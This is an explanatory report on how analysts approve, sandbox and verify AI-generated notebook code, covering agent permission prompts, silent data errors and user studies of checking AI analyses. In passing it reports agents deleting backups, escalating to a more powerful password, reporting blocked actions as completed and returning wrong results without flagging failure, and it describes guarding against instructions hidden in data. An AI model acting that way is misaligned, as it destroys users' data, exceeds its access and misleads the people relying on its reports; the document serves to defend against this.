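Some people would rather not have the guarantee. One analyst in the study by Gu and colleagues wanted the assistant to learn his usual workflow and run his standard regressions and histograms. Another suggested two settings, a "lazy mode" in which the assistant would add things to the notebook on its own and a second in which it would stay inactive until she called it.

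Having to insert code also doesn't make people read it. Two participants who used the same panel both had to put the code into the notebook and run it themselves. One, the analyst who proposed the lazy mode, distrusted a suggestion that calculated a new variable from the referees' decisions, so she checked every line against what she had in mind. The other said that the assistant had turned her into a "clicking machine". She found one of its statistical recommendations very convincing and admitted that she didn't know enough to tell whether it was right.

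## What changes when an agent can run cells itself?

Once an agent can run cells itself, generated code can run without the analyst starting it. Her remaining protection depends on when the agent must ask her first and how much its code can access, and products differ widely on both.

### One approval in Jupyter AI

According to Jupyter AI's *Getting Started*, users of version 3 install an agent separately, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and talk to it in a chat panel in JupyterLab. "Agent" here means the whole program, including the language model it uses.

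The Agent Client Protocol is a standard that carries messages between the chat panel and the agent. A second standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lets other software provide the agent with tools, which are functions it can call. Jupyter AI includes an MCP server whose tools edit notebooks and run their cells.

Suppose the analyst types "plot sales by month" into the chat, and the agent has already added a cell with the two lines of Python. Jupyter AI's description of the message flow and Agent Client Protocol's *Tool Calls* together give the steps for running it:

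1. The agent's model asks for a tool call, in this case to run the new cell.
2. The agent reports the call to the chat panel with a short title and the status "pending".
3. The agent sends a permission request, and the panel shows the analyst her choices.
4. She clicks one, and the panel sends her answer back.
5. If she allowed the call, the agent calls the notebook tool and the kernel runs the cell.
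6. The agent receives the output and reports the call as "completed" or "failed". Its model then decides what to do next.

The request in step 3 can be very short. This one follows the protocol's own example, without a few technical fields:

```json
{
  "method": "session/request_permission",
  "params": {
    "toolCall": {"toolCallId": "call_014"},
    "options": [
      {"optionId": "allow-once", "name": "Allow once"},
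      {"optionId": "reject-once", "name": "Reject"}
    ]
  }
}
```

It contains neither line of Python. The panel uses `call_014` to look up what the agent reported in step 2. That report must contain an identifier and a title, but the tool's full input is optional. An agent could therefore follow the protocol and show the analyst only a box that reads "Run cell" above two buttons. She would have to find the cell in the notebook to read it.

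Version 2 of the Agent Client Protocol improves on this for some actions. According to the newer edition of *Tool Calls*, a request can include its own explanation, and an agent using the new shell command format must include the full command and the folder it would run in. There is no equivalent format for notebook cells.

Her approval goes from the chat panel to the agent, which makes a separate call to Jupyter's MCP server to run the cell. The Agent Client Protocol doesn't require that server to check whether anyone approved the call, so the protection depends on the agent waiting for her answer.

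### Does running a cell trigger a prompt?

By default, a Jupyter AI agent should ask permission before it runs a cell. According to *Getting Started*, agents ask before doing anything except reading files in the current workspace. Jupyter AI's home page lists writing files, running commands and using MCP tools as actions that need permission, and the tool that runs cells is an MCP tool. The project's description on PyPI, the index of Python packages, lists only writing files and executing commands, but that is probably a loose summary and not an exception for cells.

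The default can change, though. The protocol allows an agent to ask for permission but doesn't require it to, and it lets the chat program answer automatically if the user's settings permit. Since Jupyter AI's *v3.1.0* (2026), released in July, users have been able to switch an agent's permission mode from the chat box. The available modes depend on the agent. JetBrains lists five for Claude's agent in JetBrains editors, including "Manual", which prompts for sensitive operations, and "Bypass permissions", which skips every check. If an agent offers a mode like "Bypass permissions" in Jupyter, a user can turn on auto-run with one menu choice.

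The permission prompt can also fail because of a bug. According to a reply in *ACP*, a Cursor forum thread about the code editor's agent, the agent never sent the permission request, so the program that should have displayed the prompt had nothing to show. The agent was rejecting actions internally and then reporting them as completed. That is safer than running them without asking, but it would mislead anyone relying on the chat to know what had run. Cursor's agent is not among those that Jupyter AI lists, but the case shows that a prompt depends on both the agent and the program that displays it. An analyst can test her own setup by asking the agent to run a cell that prints "hello" and checking whether a prompt appears.

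She should repeat the test if she works another way, such as with an agent that runs in a terminal. Jupyter AI's *Get Started* explains how to connect such an agent to the same notebook tools, and its sample request ends by telling the agent to run all the cells. These actions don't go through the chat panel, so any prompt for approval has to come from the agent's own program.

Some prompts include an "allow always" option, which tells the agent to save the answer. The protocol doesn't define how much that answer covers. *MCP*, a presentation on Jupyter's agent tools (Jain, 2026), describes a general tool called `execute_command` that can trigger more than 700 JupyterLab commands. One of them opens a file, and another restarts the kernel and runs every cell in the notebook. If the analyst clicks "allow always" when the agent tries to open a file with this tool, and the agent saves only the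 tool's name rather than the exact command, she has also allowed it to run her whole notebook.

The presentation dates from June 2026. The July release added a way to run cells directly on the server, so agents may now use a different tool. Jain also notes that agents can write to a notebook when nobody has it open in a browser. If cells also run on the server, an agent could build and run an analysis that no one is watching.

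### Writing a cell and running it

To make the sales chart, an agent must at least be able to add a cell and run it. nteract, a desktop notebook program with its own MCP server, provides `create_cell` to add a cell and `execute_cell` to run one. A third tool, `run_code`, does both in a single call.

Suppose the analyst lets the agent use `create_cell` freely but requires approval for the two tools that run code, `execute_cell` and `run_code`. If the agent creates the cell first, she can read and correct the code in the notebook, next to the cells it depends on, before she answers the approval prompt. If the agent calls `run_code` instead, no cell exists yet, so she can read the code only if the prompt displays it. Blocking both tools gives her an insert-only assistant. Blocking only `execute_cell` achieves very little, because the agent can still run the same code through `run_code`.

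The separate tools also have a disadvantage. The input to `run_code` is the code itself, but the input to `execute_cell` is an identifier such as `cell-abc123`. A prompt that shows only this identifier is about as informative as the string of letters and numbers that identified PocketOS's storage volume. The agent also has a tool for changing a cell's code, so it could in principle edit the cell after she reads it but before she clicks "Allow". A careful design would tie her approval to the exact text she saw.

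The program that runs the agent, not nteract, determines whether the agent has to ask for approval. Anthropic's *Permission policies*, which covers the company's hosted agents, shows how a developer can set a separate rule for each tool, letting one run automatically and making another wait for approval. A person who refuses a call can attach a reason, which the agent receives. An analyst who spotted the missing year could reject the cell and write "keep the year as well as the month", which is much more useful than just "no".

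marimo's *AI tools*, which describes an experimental feature, uses modes in place of prompts to separate these abilities. In "Ask" mode the assistant can only inspect the notebook. "Agent" mode adds tools for editing it, and "Code" mode has a tool for executing code. Because of marimo's automatic reruns, though, permission to edit can amount to permission to run.

A single permission can also cover many cells. Datalayer's *JupyterLab Tools* describes another MCP server for Jupyter, which by default gives agents a tool that executes every cell in the current notebook. Snowflake's agent can run one cell, a range of cells or the whole notebook. Letting an agent run the whole notebook carries the same risk as pressing "Run All", because it also runs any generated cells that the analyst hasn't read.

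### Approving a plan or approving each cell

Google's Data Science Agent, which works in Colab Enterprise notebooks, writes a plan before it writes code. Google's pages differ on how much a person approves after that.

Google Cloud's *Use natural language to analyze data with the Data Science Agent* is a tutorial on forecasting liquor sales in Iowa. The user reads the agent's plan and clicks "Accept and run". The agent then writes a cell for the first step, which has a green background while the agent waits for the user to click "Accept and run" again before running it. If the agent runs into a problem and changes its approach, it asks the user to accept the altered code. If no problems arise, the tutorial takes eight of these clicks, one for the plan and seven for code.

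In Google Cloud's BigQuery guide, by contrast, one click on the plan starts the run. Its instructions for analysing database tables say users "may be required" to click again for later steps, but its instructions for uploaded files don't mention a second click.

The two accounts are compatible if the agent starts work when the user accepts the plan and then pauses at some or all of the cells. Both pages refer to the same model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, so neither is likely to describe a much older product. The tutorial is more detailed and probably the better guide to what happens with a BigQuery table. But Google doesn't promise a pause at every cell, so a user who accepts a plan can't count on being able to read all the code before it runs.

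Neither page describes a setting that turns the pauses off. Google Cloud's *Use the Data Science Agent* doesn't either. It says the user can add suggested code without running it, add and run it, or delete it. On this evidence, Colab Enterprise doesn't offer auto-run, although a plan that runs without further clicks comes close. In May 2025, Google announced a more independent agent for the ordinary version of Colab. *Fully Reimagined* (Sharma, Kolla and Soloducho, 2025) said the agent would plan an analysis, execute the code and present its findings autonomously, and that the user could give feedback along the way.

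Plans and cells help catch different mistakes. Reading a plan takes less time and requires no knowledge of Python. In the Iowa tutorial, one step is to find the stores that sold the most gallons, and someone who wanted the stores with the highest revenue could correct that before the agent wrote any code. A plan for the analyst's chart might read "add up sales for each month from January 2024 to June 2026". She accepts it because it is what she wants, but the agent then writes the two lines that drop the year. She can find that mistake in the cell but not in the plan.

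Action-level approval covers actions that may not appear in a plan or a cell. An agent might install a package, edit a file or run a shell command while it works on the chart. Jupyter AI should show a separate prompt for each of these. If a tool requires approval only for cells, the analyst might never know that they had happened.

Databricks and Deepnote ask less of the person by default than Jupyter AI or Google does.

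| Tool | What the person approves | Default | Does an approval carry over to later steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupyter AI, chat panel | Each action except reading workspace files | The agent asks | Yes, if the agent offers "allow always" |
| Google Cloud, BigQuery guide | The plan, and possibly later steps | The agent asks | One click may cover several steps |
| Google Cloud, Iowa tutorial | The plan, then each cell | The agent asks | No |
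| Databricks | Individual actions, when it prompts | An AI classifier decides | The classifier can approve later actions without a click |
| Deepnote | Nothing in advance | Auto-run | No approval needed |

### Protections that don't need a reader

Other protections can partly or fully replace a prompt in guarding against damage, as with the version of the sales code that overwrites the original file.

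A sandbox would contain this if the agent could reach only a disposable copy of the file. Colab Enterprise works this way for uploaded files. The agent's code runs only in the notebook's runtime, a machine in Google's cloud, and an uploaded file is a copy that disappears when someone deletes the runtime. If the agent ruins that copy, the original on the analyst's laptop is unharmed. But the agent can also work with BigQuery tables, which are stored outside the runtime. If the sales data were in one of those tables and the analyst's account could change it, the sandbox would not protect the data.

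For a shared table, she needs a snapshot, a saved copy of an earlier state that someone can restore. The agent must not be able to delete the snapshot, as Grigorev's agent deleted his automatic backups. Restoring a snapshot also loses any data added after it was taken. If the company takes a snapshot at 2 a.m. and the agent deletes the orders at 4 p.m., the copy is missing 14 hours of new orders.

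Notebooks make rollback more complicated because an analysis is spread across the notebook's cells, the kernel's variables, and outside files or tables. Undoing an edit restores a cell's old code, but not rows that the new code dropped from a table in memory. Restarting the kernel and rerunning the notebook rebuilds that table, but only if the original file is intact. The Agent Client Protocol lets an agent report a file edit with both the old and new text, which is enough to reverse the edit, but a cell that overwrites a file doesn't automatically leave such a record.

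Read-only credentials are simpler. If the notebook's database account can read the sales table but not change it, the attempt to overwrite the table fails with an error. This works even if no one understands the code, and the analyst doesn't need write access to draw a chart. For a task like hers, this is probably the best protection for the effort.

This restriction has two gaps. Code that can read the table can also send it to someone else, unless something blocks the connection. The agent can also get around the restriction if it finds a more powerful password, as happened at PocketOS. Jupyter AI may not enforce such limits itself, so they have to come from the database account or the machine. 2i2c's *Report from the Jupyter and AI community meetup*, from shortly before version 3 came out, listed the lack of tool isolation as an open problem, because agents' access did not yet depend on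 the user's role or security group.

### Asking only about risky actions

A program can also require approval only for the actions most likely to cause damage. The simplest rules depend on the tool's name. In Anthropic's hosted service, tools from MCP servers need approval by default, while the built-in tools, including one for shell commands, run without approval. A developer who wants to review all code before it runs has to change the default for the built-in tools, because an agent can also run Python from a shell.

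Rules based on tool names don't suit notebooks very well. The same tool runs the cell that draws a chart and the cell that deletes a file, so telling them apart requires checking the code itself.

Under Anthropic's `auto` policy, which developers have to turn on, the server evaluates each call separately, based on the tool, its input, the agent's earlier calls and what the user has asked for. It runs calls it rates as safe, blocks those it rates as high-risk, and refers any it can't classify to a person. In the documentation's example, it blocks a command that would delete a folder of reports. The person can't overrule a block, but the agent is notified and the session continues.

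Checking earlier calls matters for tools like `execute_cell`, whose input doesn't contain the code. The policy also guards against instructions hidden in data by counting only the user's own messages as evidence of what the user wants. A comment in the sales table that tells the agent to send the data elsewhere should therefore not make that action look authorised. This defence fails if a developer passes text from strangers to the agent as though the user had written it.

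Prompting the reviewer only for selected actions can stop more harmful ones than prompting for every action, but only if the selection rule flags enough of them. The share of harmful actions stopped is the share the rule flags multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer catches. In an invented example, an analyst who has to approve every action reads quickly and catches half of the harmful ones. If a rule flags three-quarters of the harmful actions, she has time to read more carefully and catches 80 percent of those, so 60 percent are stopped before they run. If the rule flags only half, the same careful reading stops 40 percent, which is less than when she approved everything.

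None of these protections detects a silent error. The code for the twelve-bar chart works with a read-only account and contains nothing that a classifier for dangerous code should stop. The analyst could restore a snapshot, but she would have no sign that she needed to.

The result returned to the agent may not help either. After running a cell, nteract returns the outputs, a success field and an error field. For the twelve-bar chart, those fields would be `True` and `None`.

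## What can be seen by reading a cell, and what only by running it?

A reviewer can see some faults in a generated cell by reading its code, but others appear only when the code runs on the data. Three short cells show the difference using pandas, the usual Python library for working with tables.

### A cell that overwrites its own source

Here is code for the sales example in which the assistant removes orders without a date and saves the shortened table over the original file:

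```python
sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")
sales = sales.dropna(subset=["order_date"])
sales.to_csv("sales.csv", index=False)
```

The analyst can catch the problem just by noticing that the first and last lines contain the same file name. She doesn't need to know how `dropna` works. She learns much less by running the cell, which prints nothing and raises no error. By the time she can look at the table, the cell has already removed the undated orders from the file.

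If the last line saves to `path` and a cell further up the notebook sets `path`, she has to find that cell as well. She also can't learn from the code how many orders lack a date. If none do, no orders are lost. Before she runs anything that saves, she can safely check by running `sales["order_date"].isna().sum()`, which only counts the missing dates.

Checking a cell after it runs can still be soon enough if the run can be undone. *FlowBook* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2026) describes a Jupyter add-on that copies the notebook's variables before each cell runs and can also restore files. After the run, it compares what the cell read with what it wrote, and reverses the changes if the cell broke the add-on's rules. One rule forbids a cell from reading and writing the same location, so FlowBook should reject this cell and restore the orders.

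### A join that adds 50 to the total

Suppose there are three orders, of 100, 50 and 30, which add up to 180. The analyst wants to know which region each order came from, and the regions are in a separate customer table. The assistant writes:

```python
merged = orders.merge(customers, on="customer")
merged["amount"].sum()
```

The first line is a join, which pairs up rows from two tables that share a value, here the customer's name. It does what she asked, and a careful reader would approve it. But the customer table lists the second customer twice, perhaps because someone added a new row when the phone number changed. pandas pairs that customer's order with both rows:

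| Customer | Amount | Matching row in the customer table |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | A |
| B | 50 | B, first entry |
| B | 50 | B, second entry |
| C | 30 | C |

The total is now 230. The cell runs without an error, and 230 looks as reasonable as 180 to anyone who doesn't already know the answer. She couldn't have found the fault by reading the two lines, because it is in the data. Counting the rows reveals it, since there are three orders before the join and four after it, and looking up a region should never create an order.

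A row count can miss the problem too. If customer C were also absent from the customer table, pandas would drop that order by default. The joined table would have three rows, like the original, and a total of 200. Comparing the total before and after the join catches both problems. She can also add `validate="many_to_one"` to the join, which makes pandas raise an error if the customer table lists anyone twice.

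AI agents make similar mistakes. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 580 benchmark runs in which DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own work, scored zero. In 405 of them (70 percent), it returned a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure. One task was to show two top-five rankings side by side. An agent joined them without specifying how to match their rows, which produced a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five.

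The 70 percent is a share of failed runs only. Silent errors occurred in 38 percent of all 1,054 tasks. Every run used the same language model, so another model might do better or worse.

Yan and colleagues also built a system, RADAR, that records details such as row counts and column values as an agent works. It rejects a join like the one above before the join runs. With RADAR, silent errors fell from 405 to 289. Among runs that delivered an answer, mistakes in transforming the data fell from 12.4 to 3.7 percent, but mistakes in choosing data fell only from 17.6 to 15.6 percent. That makes sense, because a row count can expose a bad join but can't show whether the analyst wanted those rows.

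### A price rise that happens twice

The third cell raises every price by 20 percent:

```python
products["price"] = products["price"] * 1.2
```

The first run raises a price of 100 to 120, and if the analyst runs the cell again, the price rises to 144. The code correctly translates her request, and neither run produces an error. The second result is wrong because the cell starts from the price in the kernel's memory, which is already 120.

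This is an example of **hidden state**, where a notebook's results depend on something its cells don't show. *Plainbook* gives a simpler case, in which someone runs a cell that creates a variable, then deletes the cell. The variable is still in memory, so later cells that use it keep working until the kernel restarts.

**Out-of-order execution** means running cells in a different order from the one on the page, and it can cause the same problem. Suppose a cell above the price rise calculates the average price as 100. The analyst raises the prices, then goes back to round the average and reruns that cell. It now shows 120, but anyone reading down the page would take that for the average before the rise.

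The execution counts beside the cells can hint that a cell was rerun. If the price cell runs third and then again fourth, it displays a 4, and no cell displays a 3. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) notes that rerunning or removing cells leaves gaps like this. But rerunning a cell that only draws a chart leaves the same gap, so the reviewer can't tell from the counts whether anything changed.

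A cell that is correct on its own can therefore be wrong in its notebook. If an earlier cell has already raised the prices, the generated cell raises them again, and a reviewer who reads only the new code will find nothing wrong with it.

Crashes make this more likely. As *CRANE-LLM* (2026) explains, a cell that crashes partway through keeps the changes made by the lines before the crash. Suppose the price cell has a second line with a misspelled column name. The first line raises the price to 120, and the second stops with an error. An agent corrects the spelling and reruns the whole cell, which now finishes with a price of 144. The final code is correct and ran without an error, but the price list is wrong.

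*I-PTC* (2026), which describes a system that runs agents' code in a persistent notebook-style session, argues that hidden state is less of a problem for agents than for people. An agent's history contains every cell, output and error in order, so the model has enough information to work out that the prices rose twice. That is reasonable, but the model may not use the information. The analyst who opens the notebook afterwards may see only the corrected cell.

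The simplest fix is to leave the original column alone. `products["new_price"] = products["price"] * 1.2` gives 120 however many times she runs it. FlowBook enforces this rule, and Freund and colleagues used it to measure how often people break the rule. They ran 61 popular notebooks from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, and FlowBook flagged 203 cells in 48 of them as unsafe to rerun. For 126 of those cells, or 62 percent, the researchers could change a visible output by rerunning the flagged cell or an earlier one that used the same data. The flagged cells caused no problem as long as each cell in the notebook ran once, from top to bottom.

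Tools that automatically manage the order in which cells run may not prevent the double price rise. *Plainbook* describes marimo as free of hidden state because it follows the dependencies between cells. But Freund and colleagues point out that marimo doesn't track changes made inside an existing table, and the price cell makes that kind of change.

### How often rerunning a notebook gives the same result

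Large studies suggest that many notebooks cannot recreate their stored outputs. In 2019, Pimentel and colleagues tried to rerun 863,878 notebooks from GitHub. Only 24 percent ran without errors, according to *CRABS* (2025), and only 4 percent produced the same results, according to *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues, 2026).

Pimentel's group later tried running the cells in different orders, which raised the share of notebooks they could reproduce from 4.90 to 15.04 percent, according to *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025). For about one notebook in ten, reproducing the results seems to have depended on the order in which the cells were run.

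Most failures have more ordinary causes than hidden state. Kashiwa and colleagues tried to run 19 notebooks behind papers published in *Nature* in 2024, following the instructions and spending up to an hour on errors. Only two were fully reproducible, and 11 failed because data files were missing.

*Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2023) is more useful here because it separates crashes from changed results. In that study, 1,203 notebooks ran from top to bottom without an error, but 324 of them (27 percent) gave results that differed from the stored ones. The paper suggests that the original authors may have run some cells twice or in another order, though changes to the data since publication could also explain the differences. These studies measure notebooks in general, and none compares AI-generated cells with cells that people wrote.

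### What "I can just try it" tests

For *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks*, Huang, Ravi and colleagues (2025) watched 20 scientists at one university work on their own tasks for about 45 minutes each. Fifteen were graduate students, and about half worked in computing. Eleven of the 20 used code generated by ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot or both. Everyone who successfully added ChatGPT's code to their notebook read it first, and all but one then ran it there to see whether it did what they needed.

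People in the study sometimes read code before running it, but the group was small and knew that researchers were recording their screens. The study doesn't measure how carefully they read or how many errors they missed.

One participant said notebooks suit this way of working because, if the AI's code might be wrong, "I can just try it." Another asked Copilot for a plot and found when he ran the cell that the axis labels were unreadable, which would have been hard to predict from the code. Running a cell also exposes missing packages, invented functions and dates stored as text.

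But a run tests the code only on today's data and whatever is in the kernel at the time, and the person often judges the result by whether it looks right. The join passes because its total of 230 looks right. The cell that overwrites the sales file passes because it finishes without an error. The price cell passes because it gives the right answer the first time, although it does harm when it is run again.

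Huang and colleagues saw a similar problem with a geoscience student's loop, which was meant to update a table row by row. Instead, it rewrote a whole column on each pass and crashed on the second. When she reran the cell to see the error again, it crashed on the first pass because the failed run had already changed the data. After 15 minutes she asked the interviewer for help and learned that she had to reload the table before testing a fix.

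Leftover variables can also make faulty code run. One participant copied some code within his notebook and forgot to change a variable name. The old variable was still in memory, so Python raised no error. He spotted the mistake in a plot, but later made the same kind of mistake again and didn't notice. At the end, when the researchers asked participants to rerun their notebooks in order, two could not reproduce their earlier work.

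Running code is also the check that researchers mention most. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 written accounts from a 2025 survey, each about a single task. Researchers mentioned running the code in 53 percent of the accounts and reading it in 19 percent. The true share who read the code is probably higher, because people reported only what they thought worth writing down. One respondent usually reviewed code only after checking that it worked, and admitted to "frequently running untested code". Reviewing code after running it is fine when a cell only draws a chart, but a cell that saves a file needs review before it runs.

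People seem especially likely to trust charts. Several respondents took a plot as proof of its own correctness, and one wrote that it was "literally visually validated". The twelve-bar sales chart would probably pass that check, because it looks just like a chart of sales by month.

### Showing the values inside the code

By default, Jupyter displays only the value of a cell's last expression, so someone who runs a long cell sees the final result but not the steps that led to it. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether seeing those steps helps people judge generated code.

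They built a Python editor with an AI assistant and a live display that showed variable values beside each line and updated them as the code changed. Seventeen people took part, most of them students. Eight had the live display, while the other nine had to click a "Run" button and add print statements to see any intermediate values.

Participants had ten minutes for each of two tasks and received five ready-made AI suggestions per task. One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie, and none of the five suggestions was correct. The other was to calculate statistics from a table of dogs and fill in missing values, and two of the five suggestions were correct.

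The researchers counted six failures to judge the suggestions, all among people without the live display. On the letter task, three people submitted a wrong answer without realising it. This is overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. On the dog task, three ran out of time before they finished checking. In each task, three of the nine people without the display failed, and none of the eight with it did. A gap that large could easily be due to chance in such a small study (p = 0.206), so the result is suggestive at best.

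In the letter task, the three people who missed the error all accepted code that ignored the rule about ties. One of them never ran it. The other two tried one suggestion on the example text and saw a believable pair of letters. One of these two also relied on an incorrect comment in the code that ties were settled alphabetically. Five of the eight people with the live display found the problem by looking at the counts partway through and noticing that two pairs were tied.

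An analyst can get some of this benefit in an ordinary notebook by splitting a long cell into shorter ones or printing intermediate values. This takes more effort than glancing at a live display, and the experiment suggests the effort matters. One participant without the display had to keep editing and rerunning print statements for different suggestions, and lost track of which suggestions had looked promising.

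People with the display also seemed to spend less time reading code. On the dog task, they kept the list of suggestions open for a median of 14 percent of their time, compared with 30 percent for people without the display. The difference was statistically significant. The researchers used the time the list was open as a rough measure of reading time. People with the display also reported less mental effort and frustration on that task.

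Participants said they relied on values more in the dog task because they didn't know some of the pandas functions, so reading the code didn't help much, and because they assumed the code had to work only once, on the table in front of them. For the letter task, they assumed it had to work on any text, and they paid more attention to the code. Similarly, checking today's output may be enough for a notebook cell that the analyst will never reuse, but if she plans to run it every month, she also has to consider cases that today's data doesn't contain, such as a tie.

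Live display carries the same risk as the output previews that McNutt and colleagues showed to data scientists, because the code runs before anyone has decided to keep it. This experiment didn't test that risk.

### Read for side effects, run on a copy, then inspect the data

The analyst should first read the cell for side effects, because those have to be caught before it runs. She should look for lines that save, delete, send or install something, and for lines that change a table loaded by an earlier cell. This takes much less knowledge than checking all the logic. It would catch the overwritten file, and the price cell would stand out because `products["price"]` appears on both sides of the equals sign.

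Next, she should run the code on a copy. For a table in memory, she can make one with `trial = products.copy()`. If the code crashes or she runs it twice, she can make a new copy from the untouched original. If the code saves to a file, she needs to copy the file and change the filename in the code.

A sample is quicker to run than a full copy but can miss rare faults. If one customer in 1,000 appears twice in the customer table, a random sample of 100 orders from different customers has about a 10 percent chance of including such a customer. A sample is good for finding crashes, but she should check the total on all the data. A researcher in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues instead made two small files with answers that were easy to work out and ran the code on those. A file with a duplicate customer would expose the faulty join, but someone who hadn't thought of duplicates wouldn't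 include one.

Finally, she should inspect the data as well as the answer. She can compare row counts and totals before and after the join, and check that the sales chart has thirty bars for its thirty months. A quick look at the table isn't enough. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), a test of models preparing survey data, the worst model's scripts ran without warnings and produced variables that looked well formed. The researchers found the errors only by comparing every value with a correct version of the dataset. The analyst has no correct version, so she has to rely on facts she knows from elsewhere, such as last month's total or the number of customers.

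Before she shares the notebook, she can restart the kernel and run everything from the top, once she has dealt with any cells that change files. This exposes leftover variables and resets a price that has gone up twice. A full run is often quick. The median was 98 seconds in the notebooks that Freund and colleagues tested, although the slowest took 52 minutes and they had excluded any that needed an hour or more. Rerunning won't restore an overwritten file or fix the faulty join, which will return 230 every time.

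## Do data analysts catch errors in generated analyses?

In two studies, people who use data at work received AI-generated analyses with faults already known to the researchers. In the first, professionals at a software company could see the AI's code, its explanation and the data. In the second, marketing and sales staff saw a plain-English explanation but no code.

### Ten tasks from an AI's real answers

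For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 professionals check AI-generated analyses. (This experiment is separate from the study of referees and red cards, which Gu also led.) Most were program managers or software engineers, with between six months and 26 years of experience. Thirteen were at most "somewhat comfortable" with programming, meaning they knew the basics and could write simple programs.

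The researchers started with 660 questions that data scientists had written for notebook analyses. They picked 50 fairly complex ones that GPT-4 had answered incorrectly and gave them to Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that wrote and ran its own Python. Code Interpreter got 22 wrong. The ten tasks in the study used its real answers, eight of them wrong and two correct. Because the researchers deliberately selected failures, the study can't show how often an AI gets an analysis wrong.

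Participants had to imagine that an intern had asked the AI a question and wasn't sure of its answer. A side panel explained the goal of the analysis and what each column contained. Participants could read the code, its comments and the AI's explanation, and could sort or filter the original, intermediate and result tables. They could not run the code or ask the AI anything else. Everyone first practised on an analysis that contained an error, so they knew to watch for mistakes.

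One task asked for the cheapest time of day to fly to Chennai. The goal was to find the time with the lowest average fare for each airline, but the AI looked for the single lowest fare. With two invented flights at each time, the methods give different answers:

| Time of day | Fares | Lowest fare | Average fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 40 and 200 | 40 | 120 |
| Evening | 80 and 90 | 80 | 85 |

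The AI's method picks the morning, although the evening is cheaper on average. One participant caught the error by working through the calculation in the data tables and getting a different result.

Several of the other errors were also in code that did something sensible, and a person could only tell that it was wrong by comparing it with the goal, which was on the screen the whole time. A human reviewer should be best placed to catch this kind of misunderstanding.

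### From the procedure to the data

The 22 participants completed 52 checking sessions, each covering one person and one task, and the analysis was wrong in 39 of them. Participants began with the procedure in 41 sessions, using the explanation and the code to work out what the AI had done, and with the data in the other 11. They noticed a possible problem in 34 sessions, and in half of those they then investigated it mainly through the data.

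The Nivea task shows why participants needed to check both the procedure and the data. The AI had to find the five top-rated Nivea products in a shop's catalogue, but it missed those listed under a separate brand name, "Nivea Men". Code that selects the brand "Nivea" looks right to anyone who doesn't know about the second name. One participant started with the procedure, then spotted "Nivea Men" in the original table and concluded that the answer was wrong.

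Some participants noticed a problem because the result clashed with what they already knew, a check that requires no Python. One pointed out that "Jurassic World is not a Bollywood movie". Another thought 2,800 flights into one city in a day sounded like a lot and went back to see how the AI had counted them.

A quick check can also mislead. In a task about films and shows, the AI calculated percentages that added up to 100 across each row instead of down each column, as they should have. A finance manager said they would feel confident if the percentages in a column added up to 100. That check would expose this error, but someone who added up a row would get 100 and might stop there.

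Participants tended to notice errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions. In the hotels task, the AI treated a column named "2021" as each hotel's ranking that year, when the column was only a flag. Its explanation stated this as an assumption, which helped two participants notice the mistake. However, Gu and colleagues didn't deliberately vary whether the AI stated its assumptions, so the tasks where it did may have been easier. Newer agents still make this kind of mistake. In *MUSE* (2026), which describes a tool for understanding and steering data-science agents, unverified assumptions about how the data was organised were the most common category of agent mistake, at 56 percent.

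Participants didn't need to know Python to follow the AI's method. One with no Python experience worked out how they would do the task in the database query language SQL, then compared those steps with the AI's explanation and code comments. But several participants who couldn't follow the code were less sure of their conclusions. One couldn't tell whether the AI had done "the slicing and the dicing" properly and never reached a verdict on that analysis, which was correct.

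### Using the AI's explanation to check the AI

The question in the returned-items task was, "How many items purchased within the month of November were returned to seller?" The goal was to count distinct products, so that a company could see how many might have quality problems. The AI added up the units instead.

Suppose customers returned three units of one product and two of another. With those orders in a table called `returned`, where `sku` is the product code, the two readings look like this:

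```python
returned["quantity"].sum()    # 5 units
returned["sku"].nunique()     # 2 distinct products
```

Both lines run, and "how many items" could mean either.

One of the four participants given this task was a program manager with ten years' experience who used spreadsheets daily. This person reviewed the original orders by hand, then used the AI's explanation and code to work out what result to expect. The result matched, so they confirmed that the AI was correct.

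This is overreliance, even though the participant put effort into checking. Their check could show whether the AI had carried out its method properly, but the method was wrong. If they had worked out the answer from the goal before reading the explanation, they would have had an answer of 2 to compare with the AI's 5.

A software engineer with 15 years' experience, who was very comfortable with code, made a similar mistake on a task about flights. The AI had filtered the data in the wrong order and counted booking rows instead of distinct flights. The engineer doubted the result at first, but after exploring the data alongside the explanation and the code, decided that it "looked more or less correct".

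Both of these sessions began with a look at the data, so that step alone is not enough protection. The reviewer also needs an idea of the right answer that didn't come from the AI.

### How many of the 39 errors did they catch?

Gu and colleagues set out to describe how analysts check an AI's work, and they don't report a detection rate. Their appendix lists the steps of every session, which allows a partial count:

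| What happened | Wrong analysis (39 sessions) | Correct analysis (13 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant noticed a possible problem | 28 | 6 |
| Participant reached a verdict | 37 | 12 |
| Participant ran out of time or couldn't decide | 2 | 1 |

The appendix uses the same label whether someone accepted or rejected the analysis, so the 37 verdicts can't be counted as 37 caught errors. The researchers describe two verdicts as wrong, the program manager's and the software engineer's, which leaves at most 35 correct verdicts out of 39, or 90 percent. They also describe at least four sessions in which someone confirmed a real error. The number of errors caught is therefore between 4 and 35, too wide a range to be much use as a detection rate.

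The number of participants who noticed a possible problem doesn't measure how many caught real errors, because participants also suspected problems in correct analyses. In one task, the AI correctly identified the actor who had worked with the same director most often, but a participant became suspicious because the number of rows in a combined table didn't match their quick mental estimate.

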